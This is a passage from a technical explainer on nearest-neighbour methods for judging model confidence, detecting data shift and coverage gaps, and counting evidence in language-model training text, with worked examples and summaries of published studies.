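The score does not measure how many neighbours a case has or how close they are overall, because dividing by the total weight removes both. For example, 6 of 10 and 600 of 1,000 each score 0.2. The two applicants in the lender's example, on £18,000 and £55,000, both score 0.33 with equal weights. Weights that fall with distance make this problem worse. If each weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance to the borrower and σ is the distance to the fourth-nearest one, the applicant on £18,000 scores 0.19 and the applicant on £55,000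 scores 0.43, because the first applicant's nearest borrower happens to be the one who defaulted.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the score on images of handwritten digits and on records of heart patients, with three types of model for each. They counted a score as accurate if it was zero or positive when the model's prediction was right and negative when it was wrong. The score was as accurate as the models' own confidence. The digits were an easy test because the models were right about 97 to 99 per cent of the test images, so a program that always returned +1 would have been just as accurate. In a more realistic application, a neural network warned the crew when a ship was likely to drift from its position, and the score was accurate for 87 per cent of the network's predictions.

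They also simulated a sudden shift. The program added each new case to its store once the outcome was known and dropped the oldest. After the shift, the score recovered almost as quickly as a model they retrained after every case. Updating the store takes little computation and can keep up with concept shift when outcomes arrive quickly, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid. Once new cases have replaced the old ones, a full neighbourhood shows that the organisation has seen such inputs, but the model may never have trained on any.

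#### What users made of it

Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed ship operators about three kinds of confidence value: the case-based score, the network's raw output, and a rescaled version of an output score. The operators could explain the case-based score best in their own words, and they preferred its explanations when they saw worked examples. But when they had only descriptions of the methods, they preferred the network's raw output. They expected a good method to be complicated because judging confidence is hard in their work, and some thought comparing past cases was too simple to be accurate.

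In a survey, 40 people recruited online were asked to imagine a car that advises when to switch on self-driving. They rated past experience with the car's advice as more important than understanding how the car works out its confidence. Among five ways of presenting the advice, they ranked a general summary of past experience above the same summary with one example of the advice being wrong. The researchers suspect confirmation bias and recommend showing contradictory cases anyway. These studies measured understanding and preference. Nobody in them used the score to make a decision, so they don't show whether it improves decisions.

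### Warnings for thin data and for mixed outcomes

Shahbazi and Asudeh keep distance and disagreement apart until the last step. Their program finds the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training case and works out r, the share of training cases whose own k-th neighbour is no farther away. It then converts r into a probability that the data fail to represent the input:

P_o = Φ( (r − μ) / σ )

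Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The user estimates what fraction of the data are outliers, μ is one minus that fraction, and σ is the uncertainty in the estimate. The worked example has ten training cases, and k is 2. The new point's second-nearest neighbour is 0.286 away, and nine of the ten training cases have a closer second-nearest neighbour, so r is 0.9. With an outlier share of 20 per cent and σ of 0.1, P_o is Φ(1), or 0.84.

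For outcomes with two possible values, disagreement is the entropy of the neighbours' labels. If a share a of them has one of the labels,

P_u = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

This is 0 when the labels are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Two warnings combine the parts:

strong warning = P_o × P_u

weak warning = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

The strong warning is high only if the data are thin and the outcomes are mixed. Shahbazi and Asudeh advise users to reject a prediction that triggers it. The weak warning is high if either problem is present. In an earlier version, they called the two measures strong and weak distrust.

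The table applies the formulas to some simple cases to show how they relate to the four readings. It uses ten neighbours, equal weights for the confidence score of van der Waa and colleagues, and the default settings of μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 for the warnings.

| Distance to the tenth neighbour | Neighbours that agree with the model | Confidence score | Strong warning | Weak warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
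| Typical | 10 of 10 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Farther than for any training case | 10 of 10 | +1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Typical | 0 of 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Farther than for any training case | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.84 | 1 |

The confidence score is a perfect +1 for an input far from all the data if its distant neighbours agree. Both warnings are zero when ten close neighbours all share a label that contradicts the model's prediction, because entropy depends only on whether the neighbours agree with one another. A builder who shows just one of these numbers will therefore leave out one of the four readings. Showing the distance rank and the label agreement side by side covers all four.

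Under the default settings, P_o cannot exceed 0.84 because r cannot exceed 1, so an input slightly farther out than the farthest training case gets the same score as complete nonsense. An input at the edge of the most distant 5 per cent gets 0.69, so P_o barely separates a mildly unusual input from a one-in-a-thousand one, whereas the rank-based p-value does separate them. Entropy also rises steeply. It is 0.47 when one similar case in ten has a different outcome from the rest, and 0.97 for Iliana's six of ten. In a field like reoffending, where outcomes are hard to predict for almost everyone, the weak warning would be high for almost everyone. For outcomes with more than two values, Shahbazi and Asudeh rank the entropy against its usual level in the data set, and a builder could do the same here.

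#### How well the warnings track errors

Shahbazi and Asudeh tested the warnings on synthetic data and on seven real data sets covering house prices, diamonds, land altitude, credit-card defaults, incomes, short texts and handwritten digits. Models of every type tested made more errors on inputs with higher scores. In the four data sets with published figures, the correlation between score and performance ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 in absolute value.

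The researchers calculated those correlations by sorting test inputs into score bands 0.1 wide and comparing each band's score with the model's performance in that band. Averaging within bands removes most of the scatter, so a single input's score is probably a much weaker guide to whether the model's prediction for that input is wrong.

Very unusual inputs are rare, so for most of the real data sets the researchers moved outliers from the training data to the test data. They acknowledge that this makes outliers harder to predict than they would be in practice. When they left the outliers in the training data for four of the data sets, the pattern was similar. They also replaced their distance rule with two standard outlier detectors on two data sets and got almost the same results, which suggests the general idea matters more than the particular formula.

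Their evidence against conformal prediction is more limited, consisting of a demonstration on invented data with three classes. At all three error rates they tried, the method returned a single class for a point far from the data, implying no doubt, while the weak warning was high. A class-probability model's prediction was just as confident. The example shows that this failure can happen but does not measure how often it does.

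### Similar transactions beside a fraud alert

Fraud analysts face the problem many times a day, when a model raises an alert and they must decide whether the transaction is fraudulent. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a display built for analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. It plots the alert among the most similar past transactions, which are coloured by whether they turned out to be fraud. Closer points are more similar. If most of the nearby points are false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt this alert too.

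Weerts and colleagues compared several ways of measuring similarity. One uses SHAP values, which measure how much each feature raised or lowered the model's score. Two transactions are then similar if each feature had a similar effect on their scores. In their example, a decision tree first splits transactions by whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Two transactions that differ only in amount can look almost identical in the data but go down different branches.

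They tested the display with a simulated analyst, a formula that estimates the chance of fraud from the neighbours' outcomes and gives closer neighbours more weight. On the bank's fraud data and two of the three public data sets, ranking alerts by this estimate mostly put the true positives nearer the top than ranking them by the model's own confidence. On the fraud data and one public data set, the formula typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the model, which fits the wide intervals for small counts. An unweighted average of the neighbours' outcomes gave the worst results on every data set.

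Four analysts tried the display and rated it useful and easy to use. The simulated analyst applies its formula without error, so its results are closer to an upper limit for that strategy than to a forecast of what people would do. The tests also covered only transactions the model had flagged, so they give no information about fraud it missed.

SHAP similarity did best on three of the four data sets. It helps with judging agreement because it gathers cases that the model treated alike. It is less suitable for finding sparse coverage because, as Weerts and colleagues note, transactions with similar SHAP values can have quite different features. A new kind of payment might have many close neighbours only because its SHAP values resemble those of familiar payments. A builder who wants to check both could use SHAP values to judge agreement and recorded features to judge distance.

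### Evidence that distance predicts error

Chemists were early to test whether models are less accurate on cases unlike their training data. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues, in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator for Prediction Accuracy in QSAR* (2004), studied models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. They left some molecules out of training and compared the models' predictions for them with their measured activity. Errors were smallest for molecules that closely resembled a training molecule or had many neighbours in the training set, though the trend was weaker when the training molecules were very varied. Chemists now call the range of molecules for which a model is reliable its applicability domain, and the OECD's position is that models used to regulate chemicals should have a defined one.

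In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed detecting out-of-distribution images by their distance to the k-th nearest training case in an embedding, and this method has become a standard baseline. Stoica and colleagues compared it with model confidence (the network's highest class probability) and with a new method of their own.

Their method is based on counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes that would make the model choose another class. In its simplest version, the program finds the nearest training case in each class other than the predicted one, averages the distances in the embedding, and divides by the input's distance from the average training case:

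score = average over other classes of ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Here z is the input's embedding, c_y is the nearest training case of class y, and μ is the mean embedding of the training data. A low score is a warning, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries than familiar ones. The program has already retrieved training cases from each class, so it can show them to the user as an explanation without another search.

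The table shows results for networks trained on three collections of photographs, with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Each number is an average over four sets of unfamiliar images. The first is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The second is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

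| Training images | Model confidence | Distance to k-th neighbour | Counterfactual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91, 32% | 0.93, 24% | 0.91, 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79, 57% | 0.83, 53% | 0.97, 14% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.87, 45% | 0.89, 39% | 0.93, 34% |

The 0.93 for neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 is the average of the four separate results, used here because the published average of 0.89 does not match them.

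On average, distance to the k-th neighbour detects unfamiliar images modestly better than model confidence in all three collections. However, a distance threshold that rejects one familiar image in twenty still accepts between a quarter and a half of the unfamiliar images. A threshold that rejects only one familiar image in a hundred would accept at least as many. A distance within the normal range is therefore only weak evidence that the training data support the prediction.

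The counterfactual method did far better than the other methods on CIFAR-100, but an independent group should repeat the result before anyone relies on it. Stoica and colleagues suggest that more classes give the method more boundaries to measure. A second version, which searches harder for the smallest change, did better than the simple one on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, and a builder can't tell in advance which to choose without examples of unfamiliar inputs. Both versions could also accept an extremely distant input. High scores count as familiar, and familiar CIFAR-10 images scored 0.32 on average in the simple version, but as an input's embedding moves farther from all the training data, the two distances become nearly equal and the score approaches 1. Checking the plain neighbour distance as well would prevent this.

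These benchmarks measure whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar images, which is not quite the same as predicting errors. Most of the unfamiliar images belong to classes the network has no label for, so any label it gives them is wrong. But a lender's unusual applicant will still either repay or default, and the model may well predict which.

### Where model confidence does better

Distance does worst on new classes that resemble known ones. ImageNet-200's tests include SSB-hard, a set of images from such classes. On this set, model confidence scored 0.80 and accepted 66 per cent of the unfamiliar images, while neighbour distance scored 0.77 and accepted 74 per cent. This is probably because a dog of an unknown breed is close to training images of a known breed, so its distance is normal, while the network may still divide its probability between two known breeds. The counterfactual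 method scored 0.81 but accepted 74 per cent, the same share as distance, so it did little to solve the problem.

The simulated fraud analyst had similar trouble on one data set, Adult, a public collection of census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The neighbours' outcomes were on average a worse guide than the model's confidence, and were better only for a narrow range of neighbour counts. Weerts and colleagues do not explain why. The model may have an advantage because it uses all the records to learn how each feature affects income, while the neighbours' vote uses only a few people.

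Distance also doesn't help identify ambiguous inputs in well-covered regions. These inputs have close neighbours, and errors occur because similar cases have different outcomes. Label agreement among the neighbours and a well-calibrated confidence score can both show this ambiguity, and the confidence score is available without a search.

Both methods fail when feature collapse places an unfamiliar input close to training cases in the embedding, because the network computes its confidence from that same embedding. Only a distance measured elsewhere, such as on the recorded features or in an earlier layer, can show that the input is unfamiliar.

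Since distance and confidence fail on different inputs, a builder can flag an input if either is outside its normal range. Each check needs its own threshold, set using the held-out cases. Two checks that each flag 1 per cent of ordinary inputs will together flag up to 2 per cent, so a builder who can accept only 1 per cent in total should set each threshold to flag 0.5 per cent.

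## Finding shift and missing regions across many cases

### Counting the warnings

One flagged input is very weak evidence of a shift, because it may belong to a group that was always rare, and any threshold flags some ordinary inputs. Developers need to count the flags over a week or a month.

Suppose a system's threshold flags 1 per cent of held-out cases, and the system receives 2,000 inputs in a week. If the inputs come from the same source as the held-out cases, it should flag about 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 of them, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.5. Chance could easily produce 25 flags in a week, but it is not a believable explanation for 60, which is about nine standard deviations above the expected number.

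This calculation assumes the inputs are independent. If one patient has 40 scans in a week and a metal implant makes them all look strange, the 40 flags are evidence of only one unusual patient, so the developer should count patients instead of scans.

The calculation also assumes that the threshold flags exactly 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. With 999 held-out cases, the threshold depends on the ten most distant ones, and the true rate could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 per cent. For n new inputs and m held-out cases, this uncertainty multiplies the variance by about 1 + n/m, which raises the standard deviation here from 4.5 to 7.7. Sixty flags are still more than five standard deviations above the expected 20, but 33 flags are now only 1.7 above instead of nearly three. More held-out cases help, since 9,999 would reduce the standard deviation to 4.9.

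Checking every week creates more chances for a false alarm. A developer who investigates whenever the count is two standard deviations above the expected value will get one or two false alarms a year.

A count can also be suspiciously low. Three flags in a week would suggest that the unusual inputs have stopped arriving, perhaps because a branch has closed or a data feed has failed. Looking at all the rank-based p-values, not only the smallest, will reveal more changes of this kind. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 200 of the 2,000 should fall in each tenth of the range.

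Some shifts leave all the distances normal, as with the vision model whose customer drives only by day. To detect such a shift, the developer has to compare where the old and new cases lie.

### Testing whether old and new cases mix

Schilling published a test for this in 1986, and *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. Put the old and new cases into one pool, and label each with the sample it came from.
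2. Find the k nearest neighbours of every case in the pool.
3. Calculate the share of all case-and-neighbour pairs in which both members come from the same sample.
4. Shuffle the labels at random and calculate the share again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how many shuffles give a share at least as high as the real one. If b of B shuffles do, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

*Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (2016) explains that two samples from the same distribution mix well, so a case's nearest neighbours will often be in the other sample. If they are mostly in the case's own sample, the distributions probably differ. The paper also adapts the idea to a stream of cases that might change at an unknown time, which suits a system that developers check every week.

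Shuffling the labels takes little computation because the cases stay in place and the program can reuse its table of neighbours. It also controls false alarms without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (2026) notes that an exact version of the test, which uses every possible relabelling, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for samples of any size.

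With n₁ old cases, n₂ new ones and N in total, the share to expect if nothing has changed is

[ n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) ] / [ N(N − 1) ]

The lender's five old borrowers earn £10,000, £14,000, £17,000, £21,000 and £24,000. Suppose five recent applicants earn £22,000, £28,000, £31,000, £35,000 and £40,000, and k is 1. The three lowest-earning borrowers each have another borrower as their nearest neighbour, and the four highest-earning applicants each have another applicant. The borrowers on £21,000 and £24,000 are both closest to the applicant on £22,000, whose nearest neighbour is the borrower on £21,000. In seven of the ten pairs, both people come from the same sample, compared with an expected 4.4. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten people as old borrowers, and 42 of them give seven or more matching pairs. The p-value is 42/252, or about 0.17, which is not convincing evidence of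 a change.

Ranking the ten incomes gives a much clearer answer. The old borrowers rank as low as they actually do in only 2 of the 252 labellings, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Developers should therefore compare the recorded features one at a time before running a neighbour test. The neighbour test is more useful for images and text, where no single number captures the change, and for changes in how features combine.

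Other tests may also be more sensitive. *A new test for the multivariate two-sample problem* proposes an "energy" test, which compares distances between the samples with distances within them. In the paper's own comparison, it beat the nearest-neighbour test on almost all the changes tried. The nearest-neighbour test has an advantage here because the developer can look at the pairs behind the result.

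#### Where the test goes wrong

The test is weak when the two samples differ greatly in size. With 100,000 old cases and 2,000 new ones, 96 per cent of pairs will match even if nothing has changed, so the share can rise by only 4 percentage points, however different the new cases are. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, describes a remedy published by Chen and colleagues in 2013 that repeatedly draws smaller samples from the larger group. As with the distance threshold, if the distances come from an embedding, the old cases should be held-out cases.

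A change in spread can leave the overall share of matching pairs almost unchanged, because the share rises for old cases and falls for new ones. Suppose the old and new cases have the same average and 1,000 independent features, but the standard deviation of each feature has risen from 1 to 1.5. The average squared distance per feature is 2 between two old cases, 3.25 between an old case and a new one, and 4.5 between two new cases. Almost every case, old or new, will therefore have an old case as its nearest neighbour. The share of matching pairs is close to 100 per cent for the old cases and close to zero for the new ones, so with equal samples the overall share is about 50 per cent, the same as without any change. Reporting the two shares separately reveals the change. *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* analyses a statistic that uses both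 counts.

Schilling's procedure also assumes that every case has a unique set of nearest neighbours. This assumption fails for data like Iliana's, in which many people match exactly. For such data, *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* cites a version by Nettleton and Banerjee that works with categories.

Computation may also be a difficulty. *Trust The Typical* (2026) calls the pooled test "prohibitively expensive" for detecting unfamiliar inputs at large scale, because the program has to find all the neighbours again for each new batch. With 100,000 old cases and 2,000 new ones, that means computing about 10 billion distances. But the distances among the old cases never change, so a program that stores each old case's nearest old neighbours needs only about 200 million new distances per batch. *ASK-NN* (2026), which tests for drift in text, saves time by counting the neighbours of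 only one of the two samples, which helps most when that sample is the smaller one.

A low p-value does not mean the change is large. With hundreds of thousands of cases, a share of 51 per cent instead of 50 can be statistically significant but may not affect the model's accuracy at all.

### Working out what changed

Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, argue that people need to understand how data have changed, not just that they have, before they can decide what to do. Often the quickest way to find out is to group the flagged inputs by other information the organisation has about them, such as the hospital, the device or the date. Suppose the 60 flags in the earlier example came from scans, and one hospital supplied a tenth of the inputs.

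| | Inputs | Flags expected | Flags found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital C | 200 | 2 | 42 |
| All other hospitals | 1,800 | 18 | 18 |

The other hospitals have exactly the expected number of flags, so the problem is at Hospital C. The developer can compare Hospital C's flagged scans with the training cases the search retrieved for them. If the flagged scans are all darker, the cause may be a new scanner or a different export setting. To test this, the developer can adjust the brightness of a few scans and run the search again. If the distances return to normal, brightness was probably the cause. If the retrieved scans are mostly of children and Hospital C's are of adults with small frames, the more likely problem is that the training data lack such adults.

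Sorting the flags in enough ways will eventually produce a pattern that is due to chance. For example, if the 2,000 inputs came from 100 hospitals with 20 inputs each, one or two hospitals would probably have two or more flags by chance, at least ten times the expected rate. A pattern found in one week's flags therefore needs checking against the next week's.

#### Comparing neighbourhoods

Flags show only the unusual inputs. Babbar and colleagues describe a method that compares two whole datasets through prototypes, which are typical cases that represent the ones around them. A developer can choose the prototypes by hand, use the centres of clusters, or train a network to learn them. The program assigns each case to its closest prototype and then calculates two differences for each prototype:

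- the share of the old data assigned to it minus the share of the new data assigned to it
- the average distance from it to its old cases minus the average distance to its new cases

A large difference in shares means the mix has changed, as it would for the customer who drives only by day. A large difference in distances means the new cases resemble the prototype less (or more) than the old ones did, which could indicate a new kind of input or a change in how someone measures it. Both comparisons are necessary because even a strange case has a closest prototype and counts towards that prototype's share. An average distance can still hide a small group. If 2 per cent of a prototype's cases move ten times as far away, its average distance rises by only 18 per cent.

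In one example, Babbar and colleagues compared men and women in Adult, the census dataset also used in the fraud study. They made nine prototypes from three levels of age and three of education. Men and women had similar average distances from the prototypes but different shares for each prototype. Relatively few women resembled the prototype of a middle-aged graduate earning over $50,000.

In another example, Babbar and colleagues compared 16,058 real heart signals from smartwatches with 3,000 synthetic ones from a simulator. The synthetic signals were about as close to their prototypes as the real ones were, but too few resembled two of the prototypes and too many resembled a third, so the researchers suggest adding more varied noise to the simulator. They measured these distances in the embedding of a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, so the synthetic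 signals could still look wrong to a cardiologist in other ways.

In both examples, the researchers knew in advance which two groups they were comparing. A developer investigating an unexplained drop in accuracy has a harder task, because the relevant split may be one that nobody has thought of. Prototypes made from clusters help because nobody has to name the groups beforehand.

### When the outcomes have changed

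None of these comparisons can reveal concept shift, even with a better similarity measure, because they use only x and concept shift is a change in P(y|x). The old and new cases still mix perfectly, and the prototypes keep their shares.

The developer needs recent outcomes. Suppose 400 recent cases now have one. For each, the developer retrieves the nearest training cases and calculates how many had a positive outcome, such as a default. Averaged over the 400 cases, the neighbours' rate is 20 per cent, so about 80 of the recent cases should have defaulted. In fact, 140 did, or 35 per cent. If the old rate is taken as known, the standard error is

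√(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02

The difference of 15 percentage points is 7.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a change. The old rate is also an estimate. If it came from only 400 different training cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and the difference would still be nearly five standard errors.

Comparing each recent case with its neighbours matters because the overall default rate can rise without any concept shift. For example, employed borrowers might default 10 per cent of the time and self-employed borrowers 40 per cent. If the self-employed share grows from a third to five-sixths, the overall rate rises from 20 to 35 per cent, although neither group has become riskier. The neighbours of the new borrowers would also have a default rate of 35 per cent, so the comparison would correctly show no difference.

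The comparison still depends on the neighbours being similar enough. If the new applicants all have slightly more debt than their nearest training cases, they may default more often for that reason alone. Developers can run the same comparison on held-out cases from the training period, where the difference should be close to zero. They should also be careful with recent cases whose neighbours are distant. A real difference in outcomes can also arise because the applicants have changed in a feature missing from the records. The model's predictions are still out of date in that case.

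Recent outcomes can also be misleading. A loan can default after three months, but it counts as repaid only at the end of its term, so defaults will be overrepresented among loans that have a final outcome after six months. The lender can correct for this by comparing the share of old and new loans that defaulted within their first six months. The lender also learns outcomes only for the loans it approved, so they won't show a change among the applicants it rejects.

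Once a change is clear, the developer will want to know whether it affects everyone. Splitting the 400 cases into ten groups of 40 raises the standard error for each group to about 6 points. A 15-point difference in one of the ten groups is then weak evidence, so locating a change takes many more outcomes than detecting one.

Another method from Babbar and colleagues looks for the cases that contribute most to differences in feature importance between two datasets. They tried it on credit reports grouped by an external credit score. In the group with scores above 70, about 26 per cent of people had defaulted, but 44 of the 50 most influential cases had. Those 50 people had long credit histories and no known recent credit enquiries, and on average 99 per cent of their accounts had no late payments. They would have looked like safe borrowers from their features alone, which shows how much outcomes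 can add to a comparison. Because the method selects unusual cases, 44 of 50 is not an estimate of any group's default rate, but a lender would want to know what those borrowers had in common.

### Gaps in the training data

Developers can also look for sparse coverage before a system receives its first input. The simplest way is to count the training cases for every combination of attributes, as Asudeh and colleagues do. With many attributes, this produces a very long list of sparse combinations, most of which fall within a few broader gaps. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only the most general combinations that fall below a minimum count, which they call maximal uncovered patterns.

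A pattern, such as "child, new scanner, either ward", fixes some attributes and leaves the others open. It is uncovered if fewer training cases match it than a set minimum. An uncovered pattern is maximal if opening any one of its fixed attributes would give a pattern that reaches the minimum. The table shows invented counts for a set of hospital scans, with a minimum of 30.

| Patient and scanner | Routine ward | Emergency ward | Either ward |
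|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, old scanner | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Adult, new scanner | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| Child, old scanner | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Child, new scanner | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Three of the eight full combinations have fewer than 30 cases, but there are only two maximal uncovered patterns. One is any child on the new scanner, with 21 cases, which accounts for two of the three combinations, one for each ward. The other is a child on the old scanner in the emergency ward, with 25 cases. It is maximal because each broader pattern has enough cases, with 85 children on the old scanner, 37 children in the emergency ward and 325 emergency scans on the old scanner. A developer who checked one attribute at a time would have missed both gaps, since the data contain 106 children, 671 scans from the new scanner and 487 from the emergency ward.

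Three yes-or-no attributes give 27 patterns, and 15 give over 14 million. Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, in *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, describe ways to avoid counting them all. One algorithm starts with the most general patterns and makes them more specific. When it finds an uncovered pattern, it can skip everything more specific, because a subgroup can't have more cases than the group that contains it. Another starts with the full combinations and adds up their counts. A third moves from general to specific patterns until it finds a maximal uncovered pattern, then uses it to rule out both more general and more specific ones. No method can guarantee a fast search in every case, because the list of gaps may be enormous. Some of the listed patterns will be impossible, such as a six-year-old with a pension, and someone who knows the subject has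 to remove them.

For continuous attributes like age, Shahbazi and colleagues use a radius, because bands would exclude cases that fall just outside them. A point is covered if at least k training cases lie within the radius, and they aim to check every possible input rather than just one. With two attributes, their program can map the uncovered region exactly. With more, it tests a random sample of points and learns the region's approximate shape from the results.

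Photographs often have no recorded attributes to count. Using a classifier to supply them is risky, as Shahbazi and colleagues show with 3,000 photographs of faces, of which only 20 were of women. Three classifiers labelled 96 to 98 per cent of the photographs correctly, but only 8 to 22 per cent of those they labelled as women showed women. A count of women based on these labels would include mostly men, and could hide the gap it was supposed to find.

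They propose asking people about whole sets of pictures. If someone looks at 50 photographs and reports that none shows a woman, the program can discard all 50 after one question. If at least one does, it splits the set and asks again. It stops once the number of separate sets containing a woman reaches the minimum count. This works well for rare groups, because most sets will contain none of their members.

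### Collecting data, abstaining or narrowing the use

Collecting more cases is the most direct way to fill a gap. In the scan example, nine more children on the new scanner would bring that pattern up to 30. But the two wards would then have only 30 of these cases between them, so at least one would still fall short and become a new maximal uncovered pattern. Bringing every cell in the table up to 30 would take 44 more scans. The developer has to decide how specific the coverage needs to be, which depends on whether the difference between wards is likely to affect the scans.

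Rare cases can be expensive to find. Shahbazi and colleagues favour sources with a low price per record and a high share of the missing group. If one archive charges £2 per record and 1 per cent of its records are from that group, each useful record costs about £200. If another charges £5 per record but 10 per cent are from the group, each useful record costs about £50.

Synthetic data may be an alternative. Shahbazi and colleagues used an image generator to add pictures to a small collection of faces until each of three under-represented ethnic groups had 100. They then retrained an ethnicity classifier and tested it on real photographs.

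| Group | Training images before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40, 100 | 0.22, 0.56 |
| Hispanic | 19, 100 | 0.17, 0.36 |
| Middle Eastern | 10, 100 | 0.00, 0.41 |
| All groups | 756, 987 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Adding synthetic cases raised recall, the share of a group's members that the classifier identified correctly, for all three groups that lacked data. However, overall precision, the share of predicted labels that were correct, fell from 0.81 to 0.70. A comparison with the same number of real photographs would be useful. The system also rejects generated pictures that do not fit the existing data, which removes nonsensical pictures but could also remove the unusual examples that are most useful for a sparse group.

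If more data would take too long to obtain, the system can abstain, giving no prediction for inputs with too few neighbours and passing them to a person. Abstaining needs no new data and works even for gaps that can be identified only by distances in an embedding. However, it adds work for staff and often makes the people concerned wait longer. If the hospital scans 200 children a year on its new scanner, doctors can probably review all the scans, but they probably can't if it scans 20,000.

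Narrowing the permitted use suits a gap that the developer can describe in words. A hospital can follow an instruction such as "Do not use for children scanned on the new model" before anyone runs the software. Patterns are better for this than distances, because a hospital can't act on a rule about points more than 12.7 units from the training data. A written restriction only works if people read it, so the software should enforce it where the relevant attributes are available.

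A low count alone doesn't justify any of these remedies. Fifteen cases may be enough for a region where the relationship is simple, and 500 may be too few where it is complicated. If the developer can find even a few dozen test cases from the thin region, the model's error rate on them is better evidence than the count.

### Records that are inconsistent

A region can have plenty of training cases and still contain records that do not make sense. Suppose a hospital that treats adults and small children has a record of an adult who is 180 cm tall and weighs 20 kg. Each value appears in other records, but the two do not appear together. *Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) looks for such inconsistent cases inside the training distribution instead of inputs outside it.

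Their method models how the features vary together and uses conformal prediction to calculate a plausible range for each feature, which can then be used to check a new case's values. It doesn't involve the predictive model, so a data owner can use it before choosing one.

Checking each feature separately can reveal errors that a distance across all features would hide. With 100 independent features on the same scale, a single value four standard deviations from the average increases a case's usual distance from other cases by less than 4 per cent. The case's neighbour count might hardly change, but a range for that feature would show which value to check. The ranges would not show that there are only 21 children on the new scanner, so it helps to use both ranges and neighbour counts.

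Seedat and colleagues tested the method on medical data from different sites, on biased data and on data with concept drift (another name for concept shift). They report that it was the best at identifying where a model would be reliable. Ranges calculated from the inputs can help with concept shift only if the inputs have also changed.

### What developers ask for

For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health and recruitment what they would want to learn from training data when a model makes a mistake. Six of them developed models, and they said most of their work was preparing and correcting data. Two of the developers named distribution shift as a cause of errors. Others mentioned missing values, outdated records and wrong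 labels, and one had seen measurements entered in the wrong unit. People who only used such systems were generally not interested in the training data or had no time to look at it.

The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Participants imagined debugging a bird-identification app and a credit-scoring app. For each app, they saw a wrong prediction and chose what information about the training data would best help them understand it. They could look at one to ten training cases, and in 64 per cent of the responses they chose ten. Nobody chose fewer than three. Some might have preferred more than ten, but that was the maximum.

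Nguyen and colleagues grouped the answers by the kind of information people wanted. The most common request, made 26 times, was to find out what data were missing. Most research on influence tries to determine how the error on one test case would change if developers removed one training case, but nobody chose that question. In their comments, participants suspected that the training images were not diverse enough or that a class was poorly represented, and they often proposed collecting more. Some also wanted to examine similar errors together, as in the example of Hospital C.

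The mock-up could not show data that did not exist, so it let people give existing training cases ten times as much weight. This is a poor substitute because extra weight adds no data to an empty region. A neighbour count or a list of uncovered patterns would have addressed the participants' question more directly, but the survey offered neither. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and they measured what people preferred, not whether they fixed the errors.

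## Searching the training text of language models

Counting neighbours is harder for a large language model, because its training data are trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in this text. The text has no obvious unit to count as a case, and no recorded outcomes. A developer could count documents, passages or matching strings of words, but must first define which ones are relevant.

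In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to each question. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. Their program recognised different names for the same person or place, and took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text. They then read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 per cent contained some useful information, and the other 40 per cent did not help.

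*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both names occur in the same sentence. This should admit fewer useless documents, but it misses a biography that names Dante in one sentence and the city in the next. Counting every document that mentions Dante, whether or not it names the city, is too loose. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the name in a question and the name in its answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer predicted whether models answered correctly.

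The closest equivalent to label agreement in training text is to compare the support for the model's answer with the support for rival answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) takes this approach to explaining errors, considering the relative strength of competing associations as well as how rare a fact is.

### Exact search with suffix arrays

Infini-gram is a search engine that can count any string of words in a huge collection without reading through it. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built it on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. The text "the poet met the painter" has five positions, which sort like this:

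| Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|
| 3 | met the painter |
| 5 | painter |
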